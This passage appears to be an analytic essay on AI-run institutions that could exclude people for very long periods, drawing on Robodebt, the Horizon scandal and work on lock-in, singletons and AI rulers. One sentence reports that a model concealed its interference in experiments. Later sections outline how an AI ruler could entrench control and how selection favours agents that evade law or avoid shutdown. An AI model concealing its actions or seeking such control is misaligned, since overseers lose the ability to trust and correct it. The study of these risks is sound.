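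Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. It relied on *income averaging*, which spreads a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then spends six months unemployed and on benefits. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000 while claiming. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, the scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Someone disputing a debt might therefore need payslips that were several years old.

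The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, traced the scheme from a pilot in April 2015 to November 2019, when the government stopped using income averaging as the only basis for a debt. Services Australia, the welfare payments agency, notes that the programme had several versions under different names. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reports the commission's findings that officials ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal, and that there was dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each.

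Ministers or senior officials could have stopped Robodebt at any time. According to APRA's summary, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but it continued for almost three more years. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the rival government that took office in 2022 accused its predecessors of dismissing warnings from victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers. The scheme ended only when a case reached the Federal Court, which ruled it unlawful in late 2019.

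Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Faults in the software sometimes made it look as if money was missing from a branch. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches had contracts that made them responsible for shortfalls, and many paid from their savings. Courts convicted more than 900 people of crimes such as theft and false accounting on the basis of Horizon data, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. For most of this time, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the sub-postmasters had little access to such evidence.

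The Post Office's managers, its owner (the British government) and Fujitsu could all have intervened. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. Investigators hired by the Post Office reported faults in 2013, and it later ended their contract. In 2015, a former Fujitsu engineer told the BBC that staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. A group of 555 people led by Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, took the Post Office to the High Court, which found in December 2019 that Horizon had contained serious faults. Most of the convictions stood until Parliament overturned them together in 2024, after a television drama had caused a public outcry. Even then, the Post Office was still using Horizon, because thousands of branches needed an accounting system.

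In both cases, an official record counted as true until the accused person proved otherwise, so mistakes were hard to challenge and could easily be repeated. The town is in a similar position because it has to find every missing document before anyone reconsiders the allocation.

The comparison with a goal-less order fails in an important way because humans led both systems. Managers chose to keep them running and in some cases hid what was wrong. Judges, journalists, campaigners and politicians ended the harm. This makes it hard to tell how much of the delay came from automation and how much from people protecting their careers.

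### What changes without human staff

Every institution in these records depended on people to run it, and many fell partly for that reason. Soldiers changed sides, heirs fought over thrones, and employees told reporters what they had seen. An institution with AI staff would avoid some of these weaknesses. An AI licensing system, for example, has no heirs to fight over succession, and if it has only a local task, it has no moral objections that might lead it to expose wrongdoing.

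Some AI-run organisations might last no longer than human ones. Most companies that disappear do so for reasons other than staff rebellions, and AI systems might arrange mergers faster than people do. Drought and exhausted soil would still threaten a state with AI officials. AI-run organisations would also lack some of the human motives that prolonged Robodebt and Horizon. A system with no career to protect might disclose an embarrassing legal opinion to anyone who asked. But this isn't guaranteed, since Gemini 3.1 Pro concealed its interference in the experiments by Lynch and colleagues.

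The effect on exclusion seems clearer. Strikes, mutinies, leaks and unpaid taxes helped bring institutions down, and they also gave ordinary people a way to influence what came next. In the earlier formula, AI staff might raise or lower *L*, how long an institution lasts, but they would probably lower *q*, the chance that its successor readmits people. If AI-run organisations lasted half as long as today's companies, and *q* fell from one in fifty to one in five hundred, exclusion would last about 3,600 years on average instead of 720. These numbers are invented, but they show how the town could be excluded for longer even if AI-run firms were replaced more often.

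Courts also helped end Robodebt and Horizon. They were outside the organisations involved, had human judges and could make an official body obey. If the same AI systems, or similar ones, also ran the courts, they would process a lawsuit like any other application. AI-staffed institutions may therefore last longer than past lifespans suggest, because those lifespans come from societies in which people could still refuse to work, speak to reporters and sue. People who wanted these institutions to last could also design them to withstand other causes of failure, but in an order with no controlling goal, no one would be doing this for the order as a whole.

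## Would an AI ruler with a fixed goal exclude people for longer?

An AI ruler would have a reason to make the whole arrangement last, whereas nobody works to preserve an order that has no controlling goal. Suppose a single AI system runs the valley's river authority, bank, canals and police, and its goal is to supply the factories with as much water as possible for as long as the river flows. If the town dug a reservoir that no regulation covers, the ruler would find it and fill it in, and it would store water in advance for droughts that might threaten the canals. Such a ruler seems bound to keep people out for longer than a collection of licensing and lending systems that each do one job. But it also has weaknesses that the collection lacks, and if it falls, people may have a better chance of taking its place.

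### How an institution could last for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case that an almost permanent order would be technically feasible, though they say much less about how likely it is. They imagine an institution whose essential staff are AI systems that share its goal.

The institution has to preserve its goal exactly. It can do this by keeping several copies of every record and, when they differ, using the version most of them share. If each copy has a 1% chance of being damaged in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that most of three copies are damaged is about 0.03%, and for five copies it is about 0.001%. The institution then repairs the damaged copies from the sound ones, so errors don't build up.

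An exact record of a goal can still be ambiguous. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology that didn't exist in their day. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing the goal in an AI mind that has spent a long time learning how its makers would apply the goal to difficult cases. When a new dilemma came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of this mind and ask it for a ruling.

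A harder problem is that AI systems must learn about the world to be useful, and what they learn might change their goals. The institution could often reset its systems to a thoroughly tested version. In jobs that need long experience, such as engineering, less experienced copies would have to approve each new design. Before an important decision, the institution could run many copies of the original mind, describe the situation to each in a different way, and follow the majority. This would cancel out drift that pulled the copies in different directions. If an argument kept unsettling them, the institution could avoid it. A very cautious institution could halt philosophy and technological progress.

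Natural disasters would be a small threat, because the institution could spread whatever it needed for rebuilding across many places. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently ruining humanity this century. If that risk stayed the same, even an institution as fragile as humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI institution should do better, because large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions become global disasters mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines can run on nuclear power.

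People would have few ways to resist. With loyal AI systems doing all the essential work, only active sabotage could hurt the institution, and it could watch for that. In 2022, renting computer chips with at least roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so using them to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would drop to about $2,400 a year in twenty years.

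Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that the institution would need to go that far. It would mainly have to stop others from building very destructive weapons or settling parts of space beyond its control. Of its defences, they worry most about computer security, because a single hack might affect the whole of a centralised world.

### What the argument assumes

In this argument, the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and its goal gives it a reason to keep that dominance. Its makers have also solved the *alignment problem*, which is how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an easy version of the solution would be enough. Human-level AI would be capable enough, and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods because it could forbid everyone else to use faster ones.

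They don't discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after misaligned AI systems had taken over. A misaligned AI ruler would have its own alignment problem, because it would need its copies and successors to share its goal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with guarantees that the United States might build into its AI systems. For a guarantee to last, each system would have to refuse to help develop a successor that lacked it. According to the paper, this would probably be extremely difficult, and steering behaviour over many generations of AI would be even harder. A ruler could avoid the difficulty by never building a successor, but then it would have to prevent everyone else from building something better.

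Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about storing information and defending a dominant institution. They are less certain that AI systems' goals would stay fixed, because they have no argument that rules out every source of drift, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are especially confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by letting nothing change.

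They also remark that the world's values might become stable without much deliberate effort. This could happen if there were no major technologies left to invent, people no longer died of old age, anyone could cheaply give an AI system any goal, and AI systems competed equally well whatever their goals. The last condition matters most here, because if firms that ignore people grow faster than firms that consult them, the world's values would keep shifting toward those of the faster-growing firms. Even if all four conditions held, the AI systems would be serving many actors with lasting goals, so the resulting order would not be goal-less.

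### Mechanisms that don't need a ruler

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, builds on this argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He compares reactivating the original version of an AI system to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But several of the mechanisms he describes would also work without a constitution to preserve.

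One is *technological maturity*, the point at which society has discovered essentially everything it could discover. New inventions have often weakened whoever held power, and after that point there would be no more inventions. This would stabilise an order with no controlling goal as much as it would stabilise a ruler's. In the valley, for example, nobody would ever invent a cheap way to get water from somewhere other than the river.

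Another is the worldwide concentration of power. Competition between countries, companies and ideologies causes much of history's change, and that competition might stop if one government or dictator controlled everything. MacAskill mostly has rulers with goals in mind, but he adds that any worldwide institution would face less pressure to change. A global river authority run by thousands of narrow AI systems would also have no rivals, even if it had no goal.

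*Defence-dominance* means that holding territory is much easier than conquering it. If that became permanent, perhaps after groups had settled different star systems, the first division of territory could last indefinitely, because each holder would only need to guard its own share. But defence-dominance would protect people too. If one country still had a human government when conquest became impossible, that government could last as long as the machine-run countries around it.

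MacAskill's fourth mechanism, *lock-in escape velocity*, does seem to need someone with a goal. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their power for 10 years. They use those years to secure it for another 20, and those 20 to secure it for another 40. Each period gives them time to prepare for a longer one, so they never need a plan that works forever. In an order with no controlling goal, growing dependence on machines could have a similar effect for a while, but if people began to recover their skills, nobody would be trying to stop them.

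MacAskill thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship would probably support it, because the ruler could choose the preferences of the AI systems it created and perhaps of human children. The ruler would then need little surveillance.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) says that MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* mixes up two ways values could become locked in. An immortal power could impose fixed values, or competition could gradually make the fittest values the most common. Hanson doubts that immortality would be enough to let a power impose its values, since biologists long thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. He thinks competition might also make values converge in the long run, but a central power would probably do it much faster. If he is right, a ruler could lock in people's exclusion early,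 whereas competition might leave time for other outcomes.

### How a ruler could fail

A ruler's goal might change as it learned. Hanson notes that firms, cities and nations don't have to die of old age, yet their values often change a great deal. Resetting a ruler's AI systems would help only if their instructions and records were also sound. Some models that kept to a goal on their own drifted when given the record of a predecessor that had drifted, and Menon and colleagues found that longer records caused more drift. A ruler's restarted judges would need to learn what had happened since they last ran, possibly from systems that had already drifted.

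A ruler might also decay while its goal stayed the same. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that each change to a large piece of software tends to tie its parts more closely together, which makes the next change harder, until eventually someone replaces the whole thing. He sees the same pattern in legal systems and empires, while industries with many firms keep renewing themselves as firms come and go. This suggests that an order with no controlling goal could outlast a ruler, because it can lose its worst parts one at a time. But Hanson raises decay as a risk for world government, not as a prediction, and his software examples come from human programmers, whereas an AI ruler might be able to redesign its own systems more cleanly.

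Voting among copies has a more definite limit. Suppose each copy gets 10% of decisions wrong. If the copies' mistakes were independent, a majority of 11 copies would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if every copy got the same 1% of decisions wrong, the majority would get at least 1% wrong, however many copies voted. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

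If the mistakes of *N* copies have an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes carry about as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts by one model are worth 2.6 votes, as *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates, and a million attempts would be worth only about 3.3. The paper also describes a natural remedy for maths problems, which is to give each attempt a different strategy, and concludes that it doesn't work.

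Mixing different models helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on mathematics and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 problems. The similarities between pairs of models predicted less than half as many shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that mistakes are most alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

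These tests measure wrong answers, not changes of goal, and a ruler could check its copies more thoroughly than by voting. But if every copy found the same bad argument convincing, a vote would confirm the error. Using more varied minds could reduce this risk, though minds different enough to catch each other's mistakes might also disagree about the goal.

Such a disagreement could split the ruler. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that separate parts of an institution might interpret its goal differently and come into conflict. They suggest a central source of interpretation, but this would again create a single point of failure. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software copies of human brains, which would start to diverge as soon as they began separate lives. He still expected selection to favour groups of copies whose members were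 ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), summarises the general argument that coordination brings large gains, shared values make it easier, and sharing values has few drawbacks. So a ruler made of copies might stay united better than any human government. If it did split, people would gain influence only if a faction had some use for them.

Finally, a ruler might let people back in. MacAskill allows that a dictator could later give up power or reflect on its values, though he thinks a dictator who never has to face opposing arguments is less likely to reflect. Rulers with some goals would lose little by readmitting people. The valley's ruler cares only about water for the factories, so if it found a plentiful new source, it might lose nothing by giving the town a vote on everything else.

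People could also try to bargain with an AI ruler. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that advanced AI could make strongly binding commitments possible, including some that last indefinitely. This could remove the problem that dictators break their promises. People would need something to offer, so their best chance might come early, while their cooperation still mattered. The same technology would also let a ruler bind itself never to readmit anyone. In an order with no controlling goal, there would be nobody to bargain with. Neither the commissioner who signs the river authority's decisions nor the bank's lending system can promise the town anything.

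### How each would cope with a shock

Almost everything in this comparison comes from reasoning, since no one has observed either kind of order.

| Shock | AI ruler | Goal-less order |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disaster | Rebuilds from copies stored in many places | Surviving firms take over from those that fail |
| New technology | Can control or ban it, but risks falling behind a hidden rival | Adopts whatever pays, so particular arrangements change often |
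| Organised human resistance | Can watch for it and suppress it, but can also negotiate | Has no joint defence, but also nobody able to concede |
| Goal-directed challenger | Looks for rivals and fights them | Resists only where the challenger gets in the way of someone's job |
| Exhausted resources | Can ration them over centuries | Responds to rising prices, but nobody plans for the whole |
| Cascading failure | One flaw may disable every copy | Linked systems may fail together, but unusual ones may survive |

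The ruler would handle most of these shocks better, and its advantage seems clearest where a response requires planning for the whole system. If the river were drying up, for example, the ruler could cut the factories' water supply now to keep them running longer. A purchasing system that renews its contracts whenever the price is low enough would cut back only if the price rose in time.

An order with no controlling goal might withstand cascading failures better than an AI ruler with a fixed goal, unless its firms run on models with the same weaknesses. The 67 models in Chen's tests failed together on some problems, even though they came from 21 developers.

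A shock could also end an AI order without ending people's exclusion. A goal-directed challenger could destroy a goal-less order and rule in its place, leaving the excluded people no better off. If resources ran out, both kinds of order might collapse, but people would find it hard to regain control in a society without water or farmland. Natural disasters might help people most where machines had failed and human skills had survived.

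When a ruler falls, it may leave a single position of control empty. Weber argued that a bureaucracy loyal to an office will work for whoever takes the office over. People who seized the valley ruler's command system might likewise gain the canals, the bank and the police at once. When the goal-less valley's bank fails, another bank takes over its loans, and the town still has no authority over the river. This is a reason to expect people to benefit more often from a ruler's fall than from a failure in the goal-less valley, unless the ruler built its systems to stop working rather than serve anyone else.

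### How often people would be readmitted

The calculation that combined companies' lifespans with the chance of readmission also works for both kinds of order. Written as a rate, it is

readmission rate = rate at which arrangements are overturned × chance that the successor readmits people.

Suppose that the arrangements in an order with no controlling goal are overturned once every 50 years on average, and that 1% of their replacements readmit people. Suppose also that a ruler with a fixed goal falls once every 1,000 years on average, and that 20% of its successors readmit people. The ruler would last 20 times as long on average as each set of arrangements, but exclusion would last 5,000 years on average in both cases. People would also have the same 82% chance of still being excluded after 1,000 years.

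The calculation leaves out the possibility that the ruler readmits people without falling. If the ruler also had a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of readmitting them, the average exclusion would drop to 2,500 years.

If people were readmitted once every 5,000 years on average, the probability of exclusion lasting a million years would be e<sup>−200</sup>, or less than one in 10<sup>86</sup>. For even odds of lasting that long, readmission would have to happen only about once every 1.4 million years. A goal-less order that changed every 50 years would go through 20,000 arrangements in a million years, and for even odds, no more than about one successor in 29,000 could readmit people. A ruler with the same 20% chance of readmission at each fall could fall only about once every 290,000 years, which is roughly how long *Homo sapiens* has existed.

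These figures assume that the chances never change, but MacAskill's escape velocity is a way for a ruler to change them. Suppose a ruler has a 20% chance of falling in its first 10 years, 10% in the next 20, 5% in the 40 after that, and so on, with the risk halving each time the period doubles. The risk then shrinks so quickly that the ruler has about a 65% chance of never falling. If the risk instead stayed at 20% in each of these doubling periods, the ruler would have only about a 2% chance of lasting a million years.

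Something similar could happen in an order with no controlling goal. If the first new arrangement had a one in ten chance of readmitting people, and this chance halved with each later change because people were losing their skills, they would have about an 81% chance of never being readmitted, even if arrangements kept changing every 50 years. But the chance of readmission would have to keep falling. If it stopped falling at one in a thousand, exclusion would still end, after an average of about 50,000 more years.

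A small remaining risk of drift would also limit how long a ruler could exclude people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can't rule out every source of drift. If one they missed toppled a ruler once every 100,000 years on average, and a fifth of the successors readmitted people, exclusion would have about a 14% chance of lasting a million years. That is still far more likely than under the constant rates in the first example.

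The chances may also not be independent. In the goal-less example, one successor in a hundred readmits people. Perhaps the chance is actually 2% if people have kept the skills to run things and zero if they have lost them for good. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is still 1%, but exclusion has a 50% chance of never ending. The 20,000 changes of arrangement don't help, because if the skills are lost, the chance is zero at every change.

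Whether an AI ruler's goal leaves room for people could matter even more to how long exclusion lasts. If it does, exclusion might end within decades. If it doesn't, and the ruler reduces the risks to itself quickly enough, exclusion might last as long as the ruler has resources. An order with no controlling goal could also reach a state where readmission was almost impossible, but it would have to get there by accident and stay there without anything trying to keep it there.

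## Would an order without a goal acquire a ruler?

An order without a goal could give way to a ruler while people remain excluded. Suppose the company that owns the valley's largest factories retrains its purchasing system, and the new version happens to pursue the goal of securing water for those factories for as long as the river flows. It buys the canal company, lends the bank money on strict terms and pays for the licensing office's next upgrade. No other system is assigned to detect this pattern. Within twenty years the purchasing system might rule the valley, and the town would still have no water for its orchards.

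Over long periods, even a tiny chance of a ruler emerging would matter. If companies and offices retrain a million AI systems a year, and one retraining in a billion produces a system with both a lasting aim and the means to take over, a ruler will appear on average once every 1,000 years. At that rate, the goal-less order could easily last a century but almost certainly not a million years. These rates are invented, so we still need to know whether anything makes such a ruler likely.

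### A single agency at the top

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *singleton* for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Bostrom (2005) explains in *What is a Singleton?* that this agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The valley's ruler wouldn't qualify while an independent power elsewhere could overthrow it. A singleton could be a machine, a dictator or a democratic world republic whose citizens pursue very different goals. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race, which a goal-less order cannot do.

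Bostrom allows that a singleton could form from a shared code of conduct alone. If the code requires its followers to favour one another, holdouts gain by joining once enough others have. The valley's bank might similarly favour borrowers who keep records in its format, and those borrowers might favour suppliers who do the same. But a code creates a singleton only if it makes the whole world's behaviour coordinated and goal-oriented, which a rule about file formats wouldn't do. A reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, has a similar requirement, that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent".

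Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because political units have tended to grow, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international alliances. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he explained how one might form even after many AI systems shared power. A large organisation of loyal AI systems could outgrow its rivals, rivals could unite by treaty, or a second technological leap could give one rival a decisive lead. If AI systems did research thousands of times faster than people, a rival only a few days ahead might finish a decisive technology first. It would also have less reason to fear retaliation, because it could restore destroyed AI systems from backups.

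How much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast both rivals are improving. If their capabilities double every month, the leader is 64 times as capable as the other. If doubling takes six months, the leader is only twice as capable. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the blogger Beren (2026) leaned weakly towards thinking a runaway lead unlikely, because training a new model seemed to take three to six months at the time and companies need months or years to obtain more chips and power.

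### Copies that share an aim

Large companies have advantages over small ones. Suppose the river authority sells water to a canal company, which sells it on to farms. Both sellers are monopolies. The water costs the authority $20 a unit, and at a price of *P* dollars the farms buy 100 − *P* units. If each seller maximises its own profit, the authority charges the canal company $60, the canal company charges the farms $80, and the farms buy 20 units. The two sellers earn $1,200 between them. If they merge, their most profitable price is $60, the farms buy 40 units, and the profit is $1,600.

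The merger is worthwhile only if running the larger organisation costs less than the $400 it gains. With human staff, such costs grow faster than the workforce, because employees hide information, pursue their own careers and need supervision. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that copies of one AI system could avoid most of these costs. Since they would have the same values, they could simply ask one another for whatever they needed to know. Companies could then keep growing, and Dai sees no efficiency reason why one AI shouldn't run the whole economy. A government might reach that point first by nationalising everything and putting a single AI in charge, which would let it outgrow other countries.

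This argument depends on the copies having a common aim, and copies of a narrow system may not have one. Two copies of the valley's purchasing system, working for different factories, would bid against each other for the same water. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in the discussion of Dai's post, arguing that AI services built for separate tasks would still have conflicts of interest. Dai agreed, but saw this as a reason to expect competition to replace such services with unified systems. That reply is plausible wherever one owner can give every copy the same aim. But then the owner might be the real ruler, and Dai's example includes AI systems that all serve a supreme leader.

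Shah also doubted that competition between countries would have this effect, because an inefficient country doesn't go out of business as an inefficient company might. Antitrust laws could also stop the companies from merging. Dai answered that countries which resisted centralisation but grew more slowly would end up with little influence over the future. But Dai also recalled that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a warning about using theory to predict the future.

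### Competition that rewards ambition

A lasting aim could also emerge without any owner choosing it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks imagines companies that give their AI agents slightly different rules. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law undetected is profitable, and other companies copy it. Agents that gather resources or avoid being switched off would have similar advantages, and one that became essential to a power grid would be hard to remove. None of these agents would have to intend to spread. Hendrycks compares them to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that spreads by making an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

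The argument depends on nobody restraining the competition, and Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could restrain it. A bigger problem is that selection might produce many ambitious systems without making any of them a ruler. Hendrycks himself expects a varied population of AI agents, partly because variety makes a population more resilient.

In a post from September 2026, Beren (2026) examined when selection would leave only one kind of AI. In a fixed environment, the share of each kind is proportional to

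e<sup>*βS*</sup>,

where *S* is how successful that kind is and *β* is the strength of selection. Suppose one kind scores 1.0 and another 0.9. With *β* at 10, the better kind is 2.7 times as common as the other. With *β* at 100, it is about 22,000 times as common.

But success often depends on who else is competing. Suppose pairs of purchasing systems compete for water contracts worth $20,000. Two modest systems split a contract equally. An aggressive system takes the whole contract from a modest one, but when two aggressive systems meet, they go to court, where the winner gets the contract and the loser pays $100,000. Aggressive systems do better than modest ones when they make up less than 20% of the population, and worse when they make up more. Their share therefore tends to settle at 20%, and stronger selection can return it there faster. Beren points out that this kind of feedback helps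 explain why no single organism has taken over the biosphere.

The feedback would fail if greater intelligence were an advantage against every rival in every situation. A more intelligent system could copy any strategy a less intelligent one used and would have others besides. In Beren's scenario, a "supermind" absorbs the other AI systems or creates its own specialists to replace them, as a body has liver cells and neurons. He sees several reasons this might not happen. Extra intelligence might cost more than it earned. Some advantages also come from holding a position, such as the valley commissioner's, and a rival can't copy those even if it understands exactly how she got her job.

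Weaker rivals could also combine against a leader. Beren's earlier post compares this to multiplayer strategy games, in which players ally against whoever is winning, and suggests that several powerful AI systems could coexist indefinitely this way. But he assumes that they all understand the threat and care about their relative power. Systems with only local tasks might let an ambitious rival defeat them one at a time. An order without a goal therefore seems easier to take over than a world of many ambitious AI systems.

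Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* goes further and assumes that any intelligence without a meaningful goal is either irrelevant or a resource for an agent that has one. This seems too strong, because a narrow system can have a defensive job. The valley's competition regulator could use software to stop any company from owning more than a tenth of the canals, and the software wouldn't need a goal about who should govern. However, an ambitious system might buy the canals through eleven separate companies, and the software would stop it only if someone had programmed it to check for common ownership.

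### Merging instead of trading

AI systems with different goals might unite by agreement. Suppose one always works to promote farm exports and another to keep the river healthy. To avoid negotiating every dry summer, they could design a successor that gives exports 60% of the weight and the river 40%, transfer their pumps and money to it in stages, and then shut down.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares this choice to the one two companies face. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side hides information. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble making managers and employees serve the owners. Dai suggested that merging might suit AI systems much better than it suits companies, because a successor built for the purpose might have no interests except the ones they had agreed on.

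For a merger to work, both systems need goals stable and clear enough to build into a successor, and each must be able to check what the successor will do. The valley's licensing system has no such goal to contribute and no authority to give its office away. Merging is therefore more likely where many AI systems have lasting goals that conflict than where they have only local tasks.

Even systems with clear goals might not agree on terms. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines two people who could make a dollar together but fail because each demands sixty cents. AI systems might be able to commit themselves irrevocably, so one could commit first to refusing any deal that gave it less than 99% of the gains. Bostrom still thought that if advanced AI systems were going to agree, they would probably do so quickly. They would also need an agency powerful enough to enforce a treaty against any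 of them, which would in effect be a singleton.

### Would exploitation make AI systems coherent?

Merging requires lasting goals, but today's models are often inconsistent even in simple choices. Some decision theorists think that inconsistent agents have a reason to change. Suppose the valley's lending system prefers bond A to bond B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with C and pays a trader a dollar to swap C for B, another dollar to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. The system now has the bond it started with and is three dollars poorer, and the trader can offer the same swaps again.

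*Money-Pump Arguments* describes how an agent that violates a requirement of rationality would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. A bank that lost money this way would have to fix or replace its lending system, or risk going out of business. Over time, the surviving systems might come to act as if they were maximising a single measure of value.

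*There are no coherence theorems* disputes the mathematics behind this conclusion. It argues that no theorem shows that every agent must maximise expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) to avoid *dominated strategies*, which are strategies that some alternative beats in at least one respect and matches or beats in all others. For example, a lending system might be unable to rank a canal bond against a road bond, even with a dollar added to one of them. It might swap the canal bond for the road bond, then swap the road bond for the canal bond minus a dollar. Critics see this as another way to pump money out of the system. But the system can avoid the loss without a goal for the future if it keeps a record of its past choices and never accepts anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

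A lending system could be perfectly coherent, ranking every possible loan without contradiction, and still have no preference about who governs the valley. Competition would tend to remove only the inconsistencies that cost the bank money, so it could reward success at lending without producing any long-run goal.

A greater risk is that long-term planning might be profitable. A purchasing system that planned fifty years ahead could buy water rights cheaply long before a drought, a chance that a system planning one year ahead would miss. If such plans were profitable enough, companies would have reason to build AI systems with lasting aims, and a few of those aims might be broad enough to include control of the river. How far ahead companies can profitably plan may therefore matter more than whether traders can exploit inconsistent systems.

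### From a ruler back to competition

An order ruled by an AI could also dissolve. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered how, under uncontrolled competition, digital minds that spent time on play, art or friendship could lose ground to minds that only worked. Others might replace parts of themselves with more efficient modules they bought, until no conscious being remained. He argued that, under some conditions, only worldwide coordination could prevent this, by changing which traits competition rewards.

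Bostrom's argument for a singleton also implies that a ruler would have to control competition among its own parts. Suppose branches with a millionth of a ruler's resources start to work for their own growth and grow five percentage points a year faster than the loyal ones. If the ruler does nothing, they will have as many resources as the loyal ones in about 280 years. The ruler could prevent this by finding and resetting more than about 5% of the disloyal branches each year. Beren compares such branches to cancer.

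Distance would make the policing harder. A world government on Earth isn't a singleton, in Bostrom's sense, if independent space colonies are within reach. A ruler that sent branches to other stars couldn't correct them for years at a time.

Attempts to restrain competition could create a ruler. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, and a long period of reflection, perhaps lasting centuries, before humanity makes irreversible choices. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to enforce such limits could lock in its own values, and says that MacAskill doesn't consider this danger. In an order without a goal, an agency that could stop companies from growing at people's expense would pose the same problem, because an ambitious AI system could gain a lot by taking it over.

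If a ruler fell apart, its branches might keep pieces of its goal and fight over them. The resulting order would lack a controlling goal only if competition or retraining later left those branches pursuing only local tasks.

The world might therefore alternate between orders with a ruler and orders without a goal. If goal-less periods lasted 1,000 years on average and rulers lasted 10,000, the world would be goal-less about 9% of the time. People could remain excluded throughout, even though neither kind of order would be permanent.

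### What a new ruler would mean for people

A hostile ruler would be worse for the town than the goal-less order. The town has clean tap water because some system has the job of supplying it, and nothing in the valley has a reason to cut it off. A ruler that wanted all the water for the factories would have a reason. The residents' pensions and monthly payments would not protect them, because, as Beren points out, property in a singleton's world exists only as long as the singleton allows it.

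An indifferent ruler might leave the residents alone if its goal required nothing they had, or it might take the river without meaning them harm. A friendly ruler could give the council authority over the water, which would end the town's exclusion if other towns gained similar authority. But it could also replant the orchards well without ever asking anyone what to plant. People would then be well looked after and still excluded, though they might mind much less.

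The kind of ruler would depend on how it arose. If it grew from copies of one AI system, it might inherit the aims of the system's owner, and an owner such as an elected government could have given it some concern for the public. A ruler that emerged through ruthless competition would be less likely to have that concern, because it would have beaten rivals that spent resources on people.

If the ruler came from a merger of AI systems, its goal would mostly reflect the interests of those with something to bargain with. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory without any African representatives taking part. People without economic or military power could be left out in a similar way, unless at least one of the merging systems already cared about them.

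Suppose that one new ruler in ten readmitted people, and that nothing else did. With the same average durations of 1,000 and 10,000 years, people would be excluded for about 100,000 years on average, through ten goal-less periods and nine other rulers, all of whom they would have to survive.

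## Could people win back influence?

If nothing is trying to exclude the valley's residents, they might be able to end their exclusion themselves, or stop it before it is complete. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, makes a similar argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that most people could lose power, but he thinks it unlikely that everyone would lose it if developers learn to build AI systems that do what their makers intend. He guesses that this outcome is about ten times less likely than a small group taking nearly all the power, or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. Kulveit and several others replied to him in the discussion below the notes.

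### Owning the machines

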